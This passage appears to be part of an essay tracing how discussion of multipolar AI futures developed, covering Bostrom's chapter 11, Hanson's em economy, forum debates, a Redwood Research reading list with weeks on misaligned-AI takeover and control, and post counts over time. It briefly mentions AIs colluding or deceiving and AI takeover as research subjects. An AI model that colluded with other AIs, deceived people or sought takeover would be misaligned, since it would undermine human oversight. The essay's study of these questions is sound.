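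Some readers took only the single-winner conclusion from *Superintelligence*. The person who asked the Effective Altruism Forum about priorities in a slow takeoff had believed for years in a fast takeoff and a single winner, and cited Bostrom's book for that view. This person found the advice they needed about a world of many AIs in an interview with Critch. *Superintelligence* has a chapter on such a world, although it gives little practical advice. The EA Forum's topic page on singletons refers readers to pages 104–107 of the book, well before the part of chapter 11 on how a singleton might form.

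Around 2017, soon after *The Age of Em* came out, a contributor to the same forum argued that the field neglected such worlds and paid too much attention to a single superintelligence. The contributor named only three people who seemed to have done research on many-agent futures, including Bostrom and Hanson. The contributor also discussed Hanson's em economy as one of three scenarios worth analysing, and worried about its inequality and competition. But even this contributor took the warning about evolution from Bostrom's older paper, the predecessor of chapter 11 of *Superintelligence*, instead of from the chapter, and used the book mainly as a source for the single-winner scenario.

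One person wrote a long reply rejecting that complaint's premise. They thought a world with many superintelligent systems was already the default expectation, and considered a single one unlikely. In their view, alignment research is just as important with many AIs, but has to meet a higher standard because safe AIs would have to compete with unsafe ones. Making an AI safe therefore can't make it much less competitive.

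The reply also disputed the fear, which Bostrom and Alexander share, that competition gradually eliminates what people value. It argued that natural selection favours patient agents that gather resources, and that a patient agent can value almost anything in the long run. This is a serious objection to a large part of chapter 11. It is weaker against Bostrom's worry that minds might lose consciousness in the process, since an unconscious mind could be just as patient.

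*Multipolar AI is Underrated*, an essay inviting proposals for Foresight Institute funding, calls multipolar scenarios underexplored but says that people have widely discussed their risks. It argues that they have overlooked the dangers of putting one organization in charge, which include permanent bad values, stagnation, corrupt struggles for control, and a first strike by rivals to prevent the takeover. If that is right, people have neglected how a world of many AIs could go well. Chapter 11 wouldn't have helped much with that, and Hanson's book would have helped only readers who liked the em world.

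The essay says there are few coherent visions of such a future and offers three starting points, none of them Bostrom's or Hanson's book:

- Comprehensive AI Services, which pictures advanced AI as a large collection of specialized services, some of which help to create new ones
- Cooperative AI, the study of how AIs can cooperate with one another and with people without colluding or deceiving
- *Gaming the Future*, a proposal to extend to AIs the rights, contracts and computer security that already let strangers deal with one another

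The essay uses some of the older ideas without mentioning the older books. It treats "multipolar traps", Alexander's phrase from *Meditations on Moloch*, as ordinary vocabulary. It also suggests that AIs able to read one another's code could keep agreements that humans wouldn't dare to make because they can't see into one another's minds. Bostrom had made a related point about digital minds that let an auditor inspect their source code. People stop citing the source of an idea once it becomes widely known, so a count of citations can understate a book's influence.

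### What do people assign now?

Redwood Research's *AI Futurism Reading List* gives some idea of what newcomers read today. Redwood, a nonprofit that develops ways to use AIs safely even if they have bad goals, drew up the list for a fellowship. The list is recent enough to include an item from May 2026. Its four weeks of core readings cover the speed of AI progress, takeover by misaligned AI, control, and governance.

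Neither book appears in the weeks on progress and takeover. Chapters 4, 5 and 7 of *Superintelligence* cover many of the same topics, but fellows read newer work, such as the scenario *AI 2027* and quantitative models of takeoff. Since those weeks also leave out the single-AI chapters, the omission of chapter 11 isn't evidence that the compiler finds multipolar worlds irrelevant. *Superintelligence* came out in 2014 and is out of date on these subjects, because people have since built models and gathered data.

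Redwood Research's optional readings on conflict and bargaining include Thomas Schelling's *Arms and Influence* and *The Strategy of Conflict*. Both are from the 1960s, so age alone doesn't keep a book off the list. Schelling offers a general theory of threats and promises that applies to any two powers, whereas chapter 11 covers bargaining in a few pages. The governance week also covers many competing actors, but as with the citations to the racing paper, they are mostly human institutions, here companies and states. The compiler calls the selection opinionated, though, and one list is very little evidence.

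People still mention *The Age of Em* when they look back, as they did at the San Diego workshop, but there is less of its detail to build on because of language models.

### Why did interest return when it did?

The dates of the posts on the LessWrong page give a rough history.

| Year | Posts listed |
|---|---|
| 2015 | 1 |
| 2016–2019 | 0 |
| 2020 | 4 |
| 2021 | 1 |
| 2022 | 4 |
| 2023 | 7 |
| 2024 | 6 |
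| 2025, to September | 4 |

The empty years on the page are partly due to incomplete tagging of older posts. The page lists only one of Grace's three posts on chapter 11 and omits the reply to *Meditations on Moloch* from a member of Bostrom's institute. The complaint on the Effective Altruism Forum also came from those years. Still, four posts in 2020 and a long technical agenda in June of that year seem to mark the start of more active discussion.

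Deployed AI agents can't have caused that start, because companies didn't yet sell any that could do much. Insiders led it, though outsiders usually do when a field has long overlooked a subject. Critch worked at a centre for AI safety, and he and Krueger compared their agenda with five earlier ones on safety and alignment. That counts somewhat against sidelining, since people trained in the single-AI tradition were able to think beyond it.

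However, Critch and Krueger changed the basic terms. They broadened the definition of an AI system and dropped superintelligence as a starting point because they wanted concepts that would hold up in many possible futures. Someone who thinks the multipolar parts were neglected could argue that the old framing had discouraged multi-AI research, and that the new research directions followed once it was gone. The order of events fits that argument, but Critch and Krueger don't say that the old terms had held anyone back.

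The questioner on the Effective Altruism Forum explained that they began to ask about many AIs because arguments for a slow takeoff had weakened the case for a single winner. We would expect this if people had earlier rejected scenarios with many AIs for considered reasons. One person is a tiny sample, but this is better evidence than a rise in the number of posts because it includes the person's motive.

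Language-model agents are a better explanation for the later growth. The page lists 8 posts from the 32 months between April 2020 and November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and 18 from the 34 months after that. Two of the better-received later posts, both by Seth Herd in April 2023, are about turning language models into agents. One of them drew 102 comments, more than any other post on the page. LessWrong also published much more about AI after ChatGPT, so the multipolar share of its posts may not have grown.

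In an August 2024 post, Martín Soto called for experiments with many agents. By 2026, researchers could watch large teams of agents at work and had little reason to consult a chapter written before such systems existed. The two books could therefore continue to get few citations while research on their subject grows.

The economic questions in chapter 11 have returned in debates about wages, taxes and the ownership of capital after superintelligence. In nearly all of these debates, people assume a multipolar world, whether or not they say so. Property rights would mean little under a singleton, which could reassign everything as it liked. An economist who asks whether human shareholders will keep their wealth is therefore working on Bostrom's question, perhaps without thinking of it as a question about AI safety.

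A single winner looked natural when one company seemed far ahead. Now that several companies are close together, people probably also find it easier to imagine many AIs, but a close race is only weak evidence against a single winner.
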